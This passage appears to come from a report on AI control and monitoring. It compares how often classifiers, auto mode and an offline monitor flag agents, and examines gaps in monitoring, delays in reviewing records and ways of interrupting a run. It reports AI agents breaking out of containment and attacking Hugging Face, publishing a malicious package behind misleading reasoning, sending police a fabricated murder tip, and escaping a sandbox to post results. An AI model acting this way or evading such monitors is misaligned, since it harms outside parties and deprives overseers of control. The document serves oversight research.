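The table gives the share of turns or actions that each would have flagged or blocked.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | about 1% | Caught, but probably only because the model admitted harm | about 50% |

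The cyber classifiers would be little use for picking out a deviating agent in a hacking exercise, even though they look best. They went off within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an exercise in attacking computers. They also flagged many actions from before the models reached the internet. An agent that wasn't deviating would presumably set them off too, so an alarm during such an exercise is little evidence of deviation. Anthropic switches the classifiers off in these exercises because they flag so much.

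When the researchers removed Mythos 5's misleading reasoning and showed the offline monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share it flagged rose from 1% to about 50%. With the internal research model, however, the monitor flagged the reasoning, where the model admitted the harm, but not the instructions, actions or results. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms. Visible reasoning is also becoming less complete as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

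Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts found the Mythos 5 incident, which the offline monitor would probably have missed. A search for a known kind of incident can evidently find incidents that a more general monitor would miss.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes blocking monitors that reliably caught the behaviour in past incidents. Anthropic announced the monitors a month after disclosing those incidents, so this was not a test on unfamiliar cases.

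OpenAI's test of its July monitor has a similar weakness. OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. In one miss, the agent ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. The low rating makes sense if severity means actual damage, but an overseer who wants to know what the monitor would miss next time should probably count this miss as serious.

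The best-known incident of the summer also provides material for tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. OpenAI's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of parts of that attack and ran its own models in it. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The experiment didn't test monitors, but the cheating version could supply many realistic attacks for testing them. With only the original incident, a developer can check whether a monitor catches it but can't estimate a detection rate.

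### Runs that no monitor was reading

OpenAI had no monitoring running on the evaluation where the Hugging Face incident began, so a more accurate monitor would not have caught it at the start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containment as the main safeguard during research and close monitoring as a safeguard in internal use. If a developer relies on containment alone and the containment fails, nobody may notice until an outsider complains.

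A small gap in monitoring can contain a disproportionate share of deviating runs. In March, OpenAI monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder came from unusual or local set-ups. If deviation were 100 times as common in the unmonitored traffic as in the monitored traffic, that 0.1% would contain about 9% of all deviating runs.

OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly to close such gaps by extending monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

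Anthropic also had a gap. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was in an automated test that required it to invent example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene.

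The model had made this up. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. A monitor that only checked these rules might therefore have let the message through. A language model that compared the message with the page could probably have detected that the message was false.

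Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police had already filtered the tip out as spam, so it did not reach the murder investigators, but the police still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

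A developer that searches its records once every 90 days will find misbehaviour after 45 days on average, even with a perfect detector. More frequent searches shorten the delay, but some harm spreads quickly. In one OpenAI test, a model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published the results on GitHub too. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but others had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

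In other cases there is plenty of time to intervene. Mythos 5 decided to upload its malicious package within the first 70 of its 1,881 actions, but did not publish it until about action 1,400. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between ten and 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, a reviewer would have had at least seven hours to stop the upload, so even one who took 30 minutes would have been in time. No reviewer stopped it, and 15 outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later.

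Laws that require companies to report incidents don't solve this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that companies only have to report incidents they know about. A developer that never searches its transcripts therefore has less to report than one that searches thoroughly.

### Interrupting a run

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the developer can end the run, pause it, block one action or warn the agent. Anthropic tested warnings by replaying its incidents from just before a harmful step and adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder it never stopped. A warning right after an alarm may therefore work much better than the same warning at the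 start of a long task, but one that fails 10% of the time is too unreliable when the harm could be severe.

Auto mode, which companies that use Claude Code can run themselves, blocks the action instead. It gives the agent the reason, and the agent can then try something else. After three blocks in a row, it prompts the user to decide whether to allow the action. In Anthropic's limited tests, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack when blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

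The user hears about the problem much sooner when a larger share of actions is blocked. If blocks were independent, three in a row would take about seven actions on average at Mythos 5's block rate of 66%, 11 at Opus 4.7's rate of 55%, and 3,100 at the internal research model's rate of 7%. Real blocks probably come in clusters, which would shorten the wait, but a company should not rely on the three-block rule to reveal an agent whose actions mostly look like ordinary work. The company also has to decide who will answer the question, since an agent working overnight may have no user at the screen.
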